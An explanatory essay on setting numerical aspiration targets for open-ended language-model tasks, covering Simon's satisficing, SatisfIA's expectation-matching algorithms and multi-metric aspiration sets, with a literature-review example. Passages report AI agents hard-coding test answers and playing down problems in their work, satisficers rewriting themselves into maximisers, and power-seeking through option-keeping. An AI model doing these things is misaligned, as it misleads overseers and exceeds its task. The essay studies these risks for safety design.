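# Setting numerical targets for open-ended language-model tasks

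## Aspiration levels, and why language-model tasks lack a number to aim at

An aspiration level is a target value for some measured quantity. The agent has to reach that value rather than push the quantity as high as it can. The term comes from psychology, and in the 1950s the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon built a theory of human choice on it. Some AI safety researchers now propose building artificial agents around aspiration levels, because they think powerful agents that maximise a quantity are dangerous. An agent built this way needs one or more numbers to aim at, and most tasks people give language models don't come with any.

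The example throughout is a doctor who asks an agent, here a language model that can search, read and write over many steps, to review the literature on whether a common drug makes older patients more likely to fall. She says the review need only be "good enough". A human assistant would have a rough sense of when to stop, but the agent needs a measurable quantity and a level of it at which the work is done.

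### Simon's satisficing

Economic theory in Simon's day assumed that people can assign a value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently and compute which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in choices of any complexity. He replaced the scale of values with a function that is 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Someone selling a house may regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level. The seller looks for satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and takes the first one they find.

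Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking for a clearly good position instead of the best one, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each case. He also answered the objection that a seller who would take $16,000 would still rather have $25,000. He pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A year later he named this behaviour, writing that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, optimise.

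Simon's rule, which he admitted was vague, is that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering the level is useful because it makes some options satisfactory when none were before. A more persistent person may instead keep the same level and widen the search.

Satisficing moves much of the difficulty into choosing the aspiration level. Simon wrote that his procedure is good enough for practical purposes provided that someone can set the minimum "reasonably". In an appendix he worked out how a perfectly rational house-seller would set the lowest price to accept. On any day, that price equals what the seller can expect to get if the house does not sell that day and all later acceptance prices are optimal. Suppose that tomorrow is the last day, that the seller will then take any offer, and that tomorrow's best offer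 is equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000. Today's acceptance price should then be $16,000. Over more days, the calculation requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers, which satisficing was supposed to make unnecessary. Simon's ordinary seller therefore starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

Researchers are still studying what happens when the aspiration level is wrong. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines a learning rule for an agent that repeatedly chooses among a few actions. The rule values each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average result minus the level. Suppose the agent has spent 90% of its trials on action A, which averages 0.6, and 10% on action B, which averages 0.5. With a level of 0.55, A is worth 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and B is worth −0.005, so the agent stays with A. With a level of 0.7,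 both fall short. A is worth −0.09 and B −0.02, so the agent goes back to B, the action it knows less about. That is sensible if some action can reach 0.7, but if none can, the agent never stops exploring.

### Why alignment researchers took the idea up

Simon's chooser satisfices because he cannot do better. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this reasoning to current AI agents, which also have limited information, computing power and time, and must generate a course of action that looks adequate. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, were interested in satisficing for a different reason. They worry about an agent that can do far better than adequate on a slightly wrong measure.

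*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (Soares, 2017) approvingly quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of this mechanism. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, a system that optimises it will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. In the literature review example, an agent that maximises the number of papers cited will give up any amount of relevance, brevity or the doctor's time for one more citation, because none of these is part of its objective. If it has to cite forty papers, many possible reviews qualify, and it can choose among them on other grounds.

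That room for choice is central to the case made by SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Its members would ask a climate-managing AI to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than to maximise some complicated function of temperature and GDP. Such a goal is usually easier to meet than a maximum, so the agent has several ways of meeting it, and its designers can have it choose among them by separate safety criteria. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), a paper by members of the project, makes the same claim for a planning algorithm, that goals which do not call for a maximum leave extra degrees of freedom that the designer can use for safety. The paper describes the safety criteria as heuristic, so a reachable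 target gives the agent room to act more safely but does not ensure that it will.

SatisfIA's members do not call their approach satisficing. In their view, a satisficing agent still has an objective of which more is better, but stops trying to increase it at some point. Their agents instead have an evaluation metric, which is any quantity for which one can set a target, such as temperature, whether or not more of it is better. They reject satisficing because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

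Replacing a quantity to maximize with a target range probably does not escape Goodhart's law, because a range is also a target. The agent can still reach forty citations by citing forty irrelevant papers. But the range removes the incentive to go on to four hundred, which is useful if most of the damage comes from the extremes and much less useful if the measure is misleading from the start.

### The objection that a modest goal can have immodest consequences

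Soares, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, illustrated the standard objection with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In the example, the broom's program earns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra water adds nothing to the score, but the program selects the action with the highest expected score, so it maximises the probability that the cauldron is full. If it estimates that probability at 99.9% and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise the probability a little further, by fetching more water in case there is a leak or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Similarly, an agent that earns 1 for a review with forty relevant papers, and maximises its expected score, could go on checking the same forty papers for as long as someone pays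 for the computing time.

This applies to any agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded score. A satisficer instead stops once the expected value is high enough. With a target of nine paperclips, it may stop as soon as it is 90% sure of having made ten. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that such an agent is hardly safer, because if it can rewrite itself, it can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser, whose expected result is by definition at least as high as a satisficer's.

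One of his readers described a case where the rewrite is the only way to succeed. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected result is 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected result to exactly nine.

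The example is contrived, and other readers replied that an agent already above its level has no reason to change itself. Another comment on the post seems more damaging. It points out that a satisficing agent is not fully defined until someone specifies how it chooses between two ways of meeting the target. Armstrong's agent is indifferent between them. The freedom SatisfIA relies on is this same indifference, and a bare satisficer accepts an extreme plan that meets the target as readily as a mild one. The argument therefore depends on the rule for picking among acceptable plans. Soares's broom uses a bad rule, taking whatever makes success most certain. An agent that has to bring an expected value to a set figure, as in SatisfIA's first algorithm, gains nothing by overshooting, but it still needs a good rule for choosing the means.

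Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a more general reason not to assume that an agent is safe just because it doesn't maximise. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can go one way and die to a ghost, or go the other way and end up with a cherry or an apple. For any setting of the agent's parameters that leads it to choose death, swapping the roles of death and a fruit gives a setting that leads it to survive. Because there are two fruits and only one ghost, Pac-Man survives under most settings. Turner and Tadepalli count staying alive and keeping options open as seeking power. Their argument covers agents that maximise and agents that pick an outcome at random. It requires only that changing the parameters can redirect the agent's choice, a property they call retargetability. An aspiration level is also a setting that a user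 can change, and the argument applies where changing it redirects the agent in this way.

It is less clear how much of this applies to present systems. In a forum discussion of how AI models might come to have open-ended goals, Jemal Young said that the story of an agent maximising to become more certain has no empirical grounding so far, and that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". A forum comment is weak evidence, though it fits everyday experience with chatbots. A simpler failure is common. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks, such as hard-coding the answers to test cases or playing down problems in their work. Setting a moderate target does not rule out reaching it in these ways without doing the job.

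### A task without a reward signal

A thermostat has a built-in quantity to target, the room temperature measured by its sensor. If the occupant sets the dial to twenty degrees, he has roughly what he wanted when the sensor reads twenty. A video game also has a built-in quantity, the score, so a player could decide to stop at 10,000 points and nobody would dispute whether he had reached them.

The literature review has no built-in number to aim at, and nothing signals when the text becomes good. Its quality shows when an expert reads it closely, or when the doctor changes a prescription because of it and the change turns out well or badly. A designer who wants a number has to measure a proxy, which is something else that they hope moves with the quality. The number of papers cited is a crude proxy, and the share of claims that match their sources is a better one.

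For open-ended text, developers mostly use proxies that involve a model. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an output or to compare two outputs. It might give the review 7 out of 10, and such scores contain errors. When the judge checks an output against stated criteria, people also call it a grader or a verifier. A reward model also gives an output a single score, but it learns to do so from human preferences. Developers show people pairs of outputs, record which they prefer, and train the model to predict the choice. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, that a judge or a person checks the output against one by one. Criteria for the doctor's review might include stating its search terms and reporting the trials that found no effect.

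Researchers check a proxy against a reference judgement, which is a better assessment but harder to obtain. It may come from a group of geriatricians or from a panel of models stronger than the judge. Ideally the doctor would state her target in terms of the reference judgement, but she cannot convene a panel for every draft. The agent therefore works towards the proxy, and someone consults the reference occasionally, if at all.

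### Four choices in every target

Setting a target for the review requires choosing what to measure, what level to aim for, whether that level is a maximum, a minimum or an exact value, and whether it applies to each review or to an average.

Most tasks have more than one quantity that matters. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists timeliness, use of resources, safety and quality of outcome, and points out that the agent then needs a way to combine them and to weight them when they conflict. Simon had already suggested a way to avoid weights. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work can set a separate minimum level for each and accept any job that meets them all. More generally, an option with pay-offs V<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>2</sub>, … is satisfactory if V<sub>i</sub> ≥ k<sub>i</sub> for every i, where k<sub>i</sub> is the minimum level for the i-th pay-off.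 The person doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, but there may be no job that meets every level.

Simon's seller could learn what level to set by watching offers in the market, but there is no such market for a judge's mark. The doctor may ask for 8 out of 10, but without a reference judgement she does not know whether she could rely on a review that this judge scores 8. If she asks for too much, the agent may search without end; if she asks for too little, she gets a poor review that meets her target. *Designing for Accountable Agents* recommends changing thresholds when experience shows them to be badly calibrated, which is close to Simon's rule. But if the agent makes that adjustment and lowers the level whenever the search gets hard, a bad review of a difficult literature will count as satisfactory. This is a reason for a person to control the level, or at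 least to approve each change.

A cap is a level that the agent must not exceed, such as a word limit. A floor is a level that it must at least meet, and service-level agreements, in which a provider promises a certain standard of service, commonly state floors. A point target is a level that it must hit, such as the thermostat's twenty degrees. The form of the target determines how much of the danger of maximising remains. A floor of 8 on the judge's score still allows the agent to push towards 10 by any means that raise the score, so it does little to stop an agent from exploiting the judge's mistakes. Adding a cap of 9 removes the incentive to push towards 10.

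The last choice, whether the target applies to each output or to the average, can matter a great deal, as a comment on Armstrong's post shows. Suppose a gamble has a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its average yield is ten, so an agent that wants an average of at least nine can accept it, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. If the agent counts at most nine paperclips in any outcome before taking the average, the gamble is worth practically zero and the agent turns it down. The same choice affects reviews, though the numbers are less extreme. An average mark of 8 allows half of the reviews to score 10 and the other half 6, which may suit a publisher who orders hundreds of them, but the doctor will read only one and could get a 6.

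## A single target for an expected total: the SatisfIA algorithm

SatisfIA's first algorithm handles the simplest kind of target, a single number for a single quantity. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) describes an agent that must make the expected total of a quantity equal a given value. The expected total is the average of the total over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is attainable, the agent provably meets it.

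### What the agent computes before it acts

The agent has a world model, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. There are finitely many states, and the agent can never return to one it has left, so every task ends. Each step changes the evaluation metric by some amount δ(s, a, s′), and the total is the sum of these changes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, δ would be the reward. Here it could also be another quantity, such as the change in a client's body mass.

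Suppose the doctor's agent counts the relevant trials it finds. A state then consists of the searches the agent has made and the time left, an action is another search, and δ is the number of new relevant trials that search finds.

Before acting, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach from every state. It starts from the final states, where nothing more can happen and both values are 0, and works backwards:

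Q<sub>max</sub>(s, a) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V<sub>max</sub>(s′)]

V<sub>max</sub>(s) = the largest Q<sub>max</sub>(s, a) among the actions available in s

The agent computes Q<sub>min</sub> and V<sub>min</sub> in the same way, taking the smallest value instead of the largest. V<sub>min</sub>(s) and V<sub>max</sub>(s) are the ends of the attainable range in state s, and Q<sub>min</sub>(s, a) and Q<sub>max</sub>(s, a) are the ends if the agent takes action a there. The agent therefore has to compute what a pure maximiser and a pure minimiser would achieve, even though it is not meant to behave like either.

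### Choosing an action and passing the target on

Let T(s) be the agent's target in state s, somewhere between V<sub>min</sub>(s) and V<sub>max</sub>(s). At each step the agent does the following:

1. It gives every action a a target T(s, a). This equals T(s) if T(s) lies in the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. It picks an action a<sup>−</sup> whose target is at most T(s) and an action a<sup>+</sup> whose target is at least T(s). Such actions always exist, because T(s) is attainable.
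3. It computes p = [T(s) − T(s, a<sup>−</sup>)] / [T(s, a<sup>+</sup>) − T(s, a<sup>−</sup>)], or uses ½ if the two action targets are equal.
4. It takes a<sup>+</sup> with probability p and a<sup>−</sup> otherwise.
5. It observes the next state s′.
6. It computes how far up the action's range the action's target lay, λ = [T(s, a) − Q<sub>min</sub>(s, a)] / [Q<sub>max</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>min</sub>(s, a)], and puts the new target equally far up the new state's range, at T(s′) = V<sub>min</sub>(s′) + λ · [V<sub>max</sub>(s′) − V<sub>min</sub>(s′)].

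Suppose the agent should find 6.5 relevant trials on average. If it starts with a small specialist database (action A), it can expect a total of 2 to 6, depending on what it does next. If it starts with a large general database (action B), it can expect 7 to 10. Neither range contains 6.5, so the agent sets a target of 6 for A and 7 for B. It then chooses B with probability p = (6.5 − 6) / (7 − 6) = ½ and A otherwise, which gives an expected total of 6.5.

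The example also shows that the agent can end up maximising or minimising, which is an awkward feature of the method. If it chooses A and aims at 6, it is at the top of A's range, so λ is 1 and it acts as a maximiser would for the rest of the task. After choosing B, λ is 0 and the agent acts like a minimiser, avoiding every trial it can. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer acknowledge this and suggest computing the ranges from two more moderate policies (rules for choosing actions) instead of the maximising and minimising ones.

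The problem does not arise if some action has the target inside its range. Suppose action C is to follow up the references in a recent review article. The article is equally likely to be thin, which leaves the agent a range of 2 to 6, or thorough, which leaves it a range of 6 to 12. C's range is the average of the two, 4 to 9. The agent can keep its target of 6.5, which is halfway up that range. If the article is thin, the new target is halfway between 2 and 6, which is 4, and if it is thorough, the new target is 9. These two targets average 6.5, the original target.

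### Why the expected total comes out right

The proof works backwards from the end of the task. In a final state the remaining total is 0 and so is the target. Now suppose that the agent meets its target, on average, from every state that could come next. Then the expected total after taking action a is

Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + T(s′)] = Q<sub>min</sub>(s, a) + λ · [Q<sub>max</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>min</sub>(s, a)] = T(s, a).

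The first equality holds because the agent uses the same λ in every possible next state, so the new targets average to a point at that same relative position in the action's range. The second equality is the definition of λ. In step 3, the agent chose p so that T(s, a<sup>−</sup>) and T(s, a<sup>+</sup>) average to T(s), so it also meets its target from state s. Repeating the argument back through earlier states shows that the agent meets its target from the starting state.

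The guarantee holds only if the world model is correct and the first target is attainable. If the doctor asks for an average of 12 trials and the best possible search averages 10, no algorithm can meet her target.

It is also weak evidence of safety, because a much cruder method can achieve the same expected total. In the example with A and B, attainable totals run from 2 to 10. The agent could toss a weighted coin at the start, then maximise throughout with probability 56.25% and minimise throughout otherwise. Its expected total would again be 6.5. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer point out that an agent with the task of restoring the pre-industrial climate could similarly choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature is right. Any safety benefit therefore has to come from how the agent picks its two actions in step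 2.

### From a point to an interval

A target of exactly 6.5 is more precise than most users need, and the extra precision rules out harmless ways of doing the task. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series of posts collected by Heitzig (2024), later replaces the single value with an aspiration interval, a range in which the expected total has to fall.

The algorithm changes little. For each action, the agent picks the interval closest to its current one that fits inside the action's range and is no wider than the current one. It then uses the midpoints of the intervals to choose its two actions and the probability p, and passes both ends of the interval to the next state by the rule in step 6.

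With an interval of 5.5 to 7.5 in place of 6.5, the agent aims for 4 to 6 after A and 7 to 9 after B. The midpoints are 5 and 8, so p is again ½. The expected total is (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 if both actions end at the bottom of their intervals and (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5 if both end at the top. It therefore stays in the original interval as long as the agent meets the two smaller ones. After choosing A, the agent no longer has to maximise, since any expected total from 4 to 6 will do.

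If the upper end of the interval is the highest attainable total, the target sets only a minimum, and the agent starts out as a satisficer in Simon's sense. In the version by Dima and colleagues, it may not remain one, because the algorithm shifts the interval from state to state and shrinks it where necessary but never widens it. When the next state has a wider range of attainable totals than the action had, the top of the interval can fall below the new maximum, and the target then sets an upper limit as well as a minimum.

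### Spending the spare freedom

Many pairs of actions satisfy step 2, and the guarantee holds for all of them. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for choosing among them. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to or if it malfunctioned. It is defined as the largest Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, that any policy could produce in the future course of the world from a given state. A state with only one way forward has a disordering potential of 0, and a state where the agent can pick any of eight final outcomes has a potential of log 8. An agent that prefers low values will tend to avoid positions where it could do a great deal.

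Another criterion is distance from a default policy, which the designer might obtain by observing how people do similar work. For the doctor's review, the default could be how research assistants usually search, so the agent would favour ordinary searches over strange ones that yield the same number of trials.

The agent might now minimise one of these criteria as single-mindedly as a maximiser pursues its reward, so Dima and colleagues advise against strict minimisation. Their agent computes a weighted sum of the criteria for each action and picks an action at random, with probability proportional to exp(−β × the weighted sum), so that actions with a lower sum are more likely but none is certain. They also regard the randomness as a safety measure, because an action picked at random from many adequate ones is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

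Simple criteria meant to prevent extreme actions can still produce them. Heitzig tried two on an agent that has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick or eat at most six a day. The first favoured actions that kept the target near the middle of the attainable range, and the agent picked six apples on the first day, six on the second and two on the third, then rested for the remaining days. The second favoured moderate daily changes, and the agent did nothing for four days, picked two apples on the fifth, and then had to pick six on each of the last two. Both criteria failed because they consider only one step at a time. Disordering potential takes later steps into account, but toy examples can't show whether it makes a capable agent safer.

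### An average of 7, or a 7 every time

The algorithm controls only the average, so an agent with a target of 7 for the judge's mark can meet it by scoring 10 on 70% of its reviews and 0 on the other 30%. A target interval of 6.5 to 7.5 does not prevent this, because it also applies only to the average.

This is fine for some tasks. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer give the example of a robot butler who buys apples for a household that eats 21 a week and likes to have five in reserve. If x apples are left, the butler's target is 21 + (5 − x). When it buys too many, x is higher the following week and the target falls, so the surplus makes up for a shortage at another time. The doctor gets no such correction because she has only one review.

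An expectation target can require the agent to do worse than it could. Suppose the target is 10 relevant trials, and the agent's first search will find either 15 or 1, with equal probability. If it finds 1, the agent could then find up to 9 more and reach the target exactly. But the agent already has 15 in the lucky case, so the average is 10 only if it finishes with 5 in the unlucky case. The algorithm therefore has the agent find 4 more trials and stop, which leaves the doctor with half of what she asked for because the first search could have found 15.

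One remedy is to limit the spread as well as the average. The marks in the first example have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a limit of 1 would exclude them. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer describe a stricter version of the butler's task, with an expected stock of 26 apples, a standard deviation of at most 3, and at most a 5% chance of having fewer than 10. Their basic algorithm does not guarantee such limits, although small design choices affect the spread. In one example, an agent has two days to buy one apple and can buy at most one a day. With the rule in step 1, it always ends up with exactly one. If it instead put each action's target at the same relative position in the action's range, it would still average one apple, but it would end up with none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time.

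The metric can also be defined so that its average describes individual outputs. Dima and colleagues note that if a metric is 1 when the task ends in an acceptable state and 0 when it does not, its expected total is the probability of an acceptable result. The doctor could call a review acceptable if the judge gives it between 6.5 and 8, and set a target interval of 0.95 to 1 for that probability. The original guarantee covers this target, which applies to each output and allows up to a 5% chance of failure. The interval is important because an agent that could succeed every time would have to fail on purpose in one case out of twenty to meet a target of exactly 0.95.

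Targets for each output are harder to reach than targets for an average. A shopper who can only buy apples in packs of three can average 2.5 apples per trip but can't buy exactly 2.5 on any one trip, so a target for each output usually needs some tolerance. An agent writing text can enforce such a target by having each draft scored before delivering it. If 70% of drafts score at least 7, and 7 is the minimum, the agent needs about 1.4 drafts per review on average. This removes the reviews that the judge scores as bad, but not the bad ones that it scores too generously.

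### Learning the ranges instead of computing them

Before SatisfIA turned to planning, Clément Dumas tried to build an agent that learned to hit a target without a world model, during a two-month internship with Heitzig in 2023. He started from Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action and corrects the estimate after every step. The corrected estimate is the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the next state. Dumas replaced the best action's value with a value that lies a fraction λ of the way from the worst action's value to the best action's. With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent minimises total reward.

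In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among options with noisy payoffs, and its choices affect nothing else. There the total rose in proportion to λ, as the theory predicts, so the designer could pick λ to get the total they wanted. This stopped working once actions also affected later states. In one two-step example the expected total was 20λ², so setting λ to 0.5 gave 5 instead of 10. In a small boat-racing simulation the total also seemed to grow with the square of λ.

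Dumas then let the agent start from a target total and work out a new λ at every step, much as in step 6 above. This gave promising results in the bandit problem but not in more complex environments. Ordinary Q-learning only has to rank the actions correctly, since it always takes the best one. Rescaling a target requires the actual values, and early in training the estimates were too low. Large totals therefore appeared unattainable, so the agent began each episode by maximising, whatever its target was, and overshot. With more training it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode.

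Subtracting each reward from the target was more stable than rescaling, even though it can leave the agent with a target it cannot reach. In a later variant, the agent learned the upper and lower estimates separately. Both estimates were still too low after 100,000 training steps, but after a million, rescaling did as well as subtraction in the bandit problem and the boat race. Rescaling still did poorly on an empty grid where the agent only had to walk to an exit. Dumas suspected, but had not tested, that the two estimates came from experience of different parts of the grid.

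*Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulties more to the learning algorithms than to the idea of a target, and reports that planning with a given model worked much better. Dima and colleagues later mention preliminary experiments in which learning looks viable for a single metric. Dumas's results come from a short first project and don't show that the approach must fail. But his explanation applies to any agent that has to estimate its attainable range, because errors in that estimate become errors in the target.

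### What a language-model agent lacks

SatisfIA tests its designs in small simulated worlds, and its members do not seem to have published a test with a language model. Heitzig's more recent work moves away from aspirations. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a measure of people's power to attain a wide range of goals. An AI system then softly maximises this measure, which means it is more likely, but not certain, to choose actions with higher values. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes a similar approach. Both papers mention language models as a possible source of information about the goals people might have.

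The 2024 algorithm, as it stands, would be hard to transfer to a language model. Jacobs and colleagues assume that programmers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the world model, so that they can prove things about the rule. This excludes an agent that consists of one large neural network. A developer could put such a rule in a program that calls a language model, but the rule would still need a metric, a world model and the attainable ranges.

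The metric is formally the easiest of these to supply. A judge gives a mark only when the review is finished, so δ can be 0 at every step except the last, where it equals the mark. The guarantee does not cover whether the mark measures quality.

A world model is much harder to provide. For every search and every sentence it might write, the agent would need to know the probabilities of what follows and the effect on the final mark. It also could not work backwards through all the possibilities, because a thousand-word text with only two options for each word has about 10<sup>301</sup> versions.

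Without a world model, the agent cannot compute its attainable ranges, but it might estimate them. Following the suggestion to use moderate policies, a developer could write one prompt that asks for a quick review and another that asks for a thorough one, then have the judge score many samples of each. If the quick reviews average 5 and the thorough ones 8, using the thorough prompt two times out of three gives an average of 7. This is the simplest form of the algorithm, with a single decision at the start. If both estimates are a point too high, the true average is 6. Even if the estimates are correct, a doctor who asked for a 7 has a one-in-three chance of getting the quick review.

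## Several targets at once: aspiration sets

The doctor probably has more than one target in mind. She wants the review to cover most of the relevant trials and to be short enough to read between patients. Dima and colleagues extended the scalar algorithm to cases like hers. Their agent tracks several evaluation metrics as a vector, and the user supplies an aspiration set, the region of values she would accept.

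Their example is a shopper who must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. If o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the total cost, the aspiration set is

{(o, a, c) : o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, c ≤ o + a = 10}.

Four oranges and six apples for €9 fall inside the aspiration set, and so do ten apples for €10. As with Simon's separate minimum levels, the user doesn't need to set weights, and the agent doesn't add the metrics into a single score as it would with a weighted rubric.

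The target still applies only to expected totals, so the set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable vectors must also be acceptable. A user who would take ten oranges or ten apples, but not some of each, cannot express this as an aspiration set, because the set would also have to include their average, five of each.

### Three reference policies and a triangle

With one metric, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach. With two, the reachable pairs of expected totals form a region that Dima and colleagues call the feasibility set. This region is a convex polygon that can have many corners, and the agent would need a separate polygon for every state. They therefore approximate it from the inside. For d metrics they choose d + 1 reference policies, compute the vector of expected totals that each would produce from every state, and work only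 with weighted averages of those vectors. These averages form a simplex, which is an interval for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three.

Let the doctor's metrics be the number of relevant trials that the review covers and its length in pages. She would like eight trials in five pages, and the agent has these three reference policies:

| Reference policy | Expected trials | Expected pages | Weight |
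|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Describe every trial at length | 10 | 10 | 0.425 |
| List every trial in a compact table | 10 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Weighted average | 8 | 5 | 1 |

An agent can use the weights as probabilities for picking one policy at the start. On average, it then covers 0.425 × 10 + 0.375 × 10 = 8 trials in 0.425 × 10 + 0.375 × 2 = 5 pages. Every point in the triangle has exactly one such set of weights.

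If she now asks for eight trials in one page, the only weights that add up to 1 and give an average of (8, 1) are 0.2, −0.075 and 0.875. A probability can't be negative, so the point lies outside the triangle and no mixture of these three policies reaches it.

The request can still be met. Putting the eight largest trials into a one-page table would meet it exactly, but that policy was not among the three. Dima and colleagues prove that every feasible target lies in the simplex of some d + 1 policies, and that these can be policies that always take the same action in the same state. To find them, their method first computes a policy in an arbitrary direction from a feasible target. It computes each later policy in the average direction from the vectors found so far towards the target, and stops when d + 1 of the vectors surround the target.

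### Passing the set from step to step

The algorithm chooses again at every step, as the scalar algorithm does, because picking a whole policy at the start would leave the doctor with nothing 20% of the time. It therefore needs a rule for carrying the target from one step to the next.

For a single target point, the rule is to keep the same weights when the corners change. Suppose the table gives the triangle for searching a database that is equally likely to be poor or rich. The corners become (0, 0), (6, 6) and (6, 2) if it is poor, and (0, 0), (14, 14) and (14, 2) if it is rich. Applying the old weights to the new corners gives a target of 4.8 trials in 3.3 pages for a poor database and 11.2 trials in 6.7 pages for a rich one. These targets average eight trials in five pages.

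If the doctor accepts anything from seven to nine trials in four to six pages, her aspiration set is a square centred on (8, 5). With one metric, the agent could stretch or squeeze the interval along with the attainable range. With several metrics, the simplices can stretch in different directions in different states, so the average of the stretched sets can extend beyond the original set. Dima and colleagues therefore move the set's centre to the new target point without changing the set's shape, and shrink the set if part of it falls outside the new simplex.

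In the poor case, the shifted square runs from 3.8 to 5.8 trials and from 2.3 to 4.3 pages. One of its corners, 3.8 trials in 4.3 pages, is outside the triangle, because no reference policy uses more than a page per trial. The agent has to shrink the square's sides by a quarter, so that it runs from 4.05 to 5.55 trials and from 2.55 to 4.05 pages. In the rich case, the whole square fits.

The agent also has to choose an action. There may be no single action whose simplex contains the target, so the agent randomizes among several candidates. It picks the first freely from all available actions. Then, for each corner of the current simplex, it picks a candidate whose simplex lies between the target and that corner. It shifts and shrinks the aspiration set to fit inside each candidate's simplex. Finally, it looks for probabilities for the candidates that bring the average of these sets back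 into the original set, giving the freely chosen candidate the highest probability it can.

To simplify, take the point (8, 5), or eight trials in five pages, as the target again. The free candidate might be to follow up every reference in a textbook chapter, which would need a target of 9 trials in 7.75 pages. A quick search, towards (0, 0), has a target of 6 trials in 3.75 pages. Reusing a published table, towards (10, 2), has a target of 9 trials in 3.5 pages. If the agent takes each with a probability of one third, it averages exactly eight trials in five pages. Suitable probabilities always exist, because the corners surround the target and shifts towards them can cancel out. The designer can use the safety criteria described earlier to pick the candidates, especially the free one.

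### The guarantee and what it costs

If the world model is correct and the aspiration set overlaps the first simplex, the expected totals fall within the set no matter how the agent picks its candidates.

Evaluating the reference policies takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, each choice of action takes time of order d<sup>4</sup> times the number of actions, where d is the number of metrics, provided the aspiration set is itself a simplex. Going from two metrics to thirty multiplies this bound by about 50,000.

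The shape of the set can matter more than the number of metrics, because the general bound also grows with the number of corners. A user would find it most natural to state a floor and a cap for each metric, but with thirty metrics this gives a box with 2<sup>30</sup> corners, more than a billion. Stating a floor for each metric and a single cap on their sum gives a simplex with 31 corners, and therefore a smaller bound.

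Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search for reference policies takes, so they measured it. They generated random decision trees with ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results per action, which gives about a million final states. Each step added a random amount between 0 and 1 to every metric, and the target total for each metric was 5. They ran the search 1,000 times for each number of metrics, d, from one to eight, and it tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average. At that rate, thirty metrics would take fewer than 61 tries on average. But an agent acting at random in these trees would also average 5 on each metric, so the target was probably far from the edge of the feasible region, and the test provides little evidence about demanding targets.

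They also made a video of one run on a five-by-five grid, with two metrics and ten moves. The aspiration set shrank at each move until only one point was left, still inside the original set.

### Goal programming and reference points

Operations researchers were setting several targets at once by the 1950s. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, date their method, goal programming, to about 1952. The planner names a goal for each criterion and looks for the plan that meets the goals "as closely as possible". In the typical version, the planner chooses the plan x that minimises

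Σ<sub>i</sub> |f<sub>i</sub>(x) − g<sub>i</sub>|,

where f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the plan's value on criterion i and g<sub>i</sub> is the goal.

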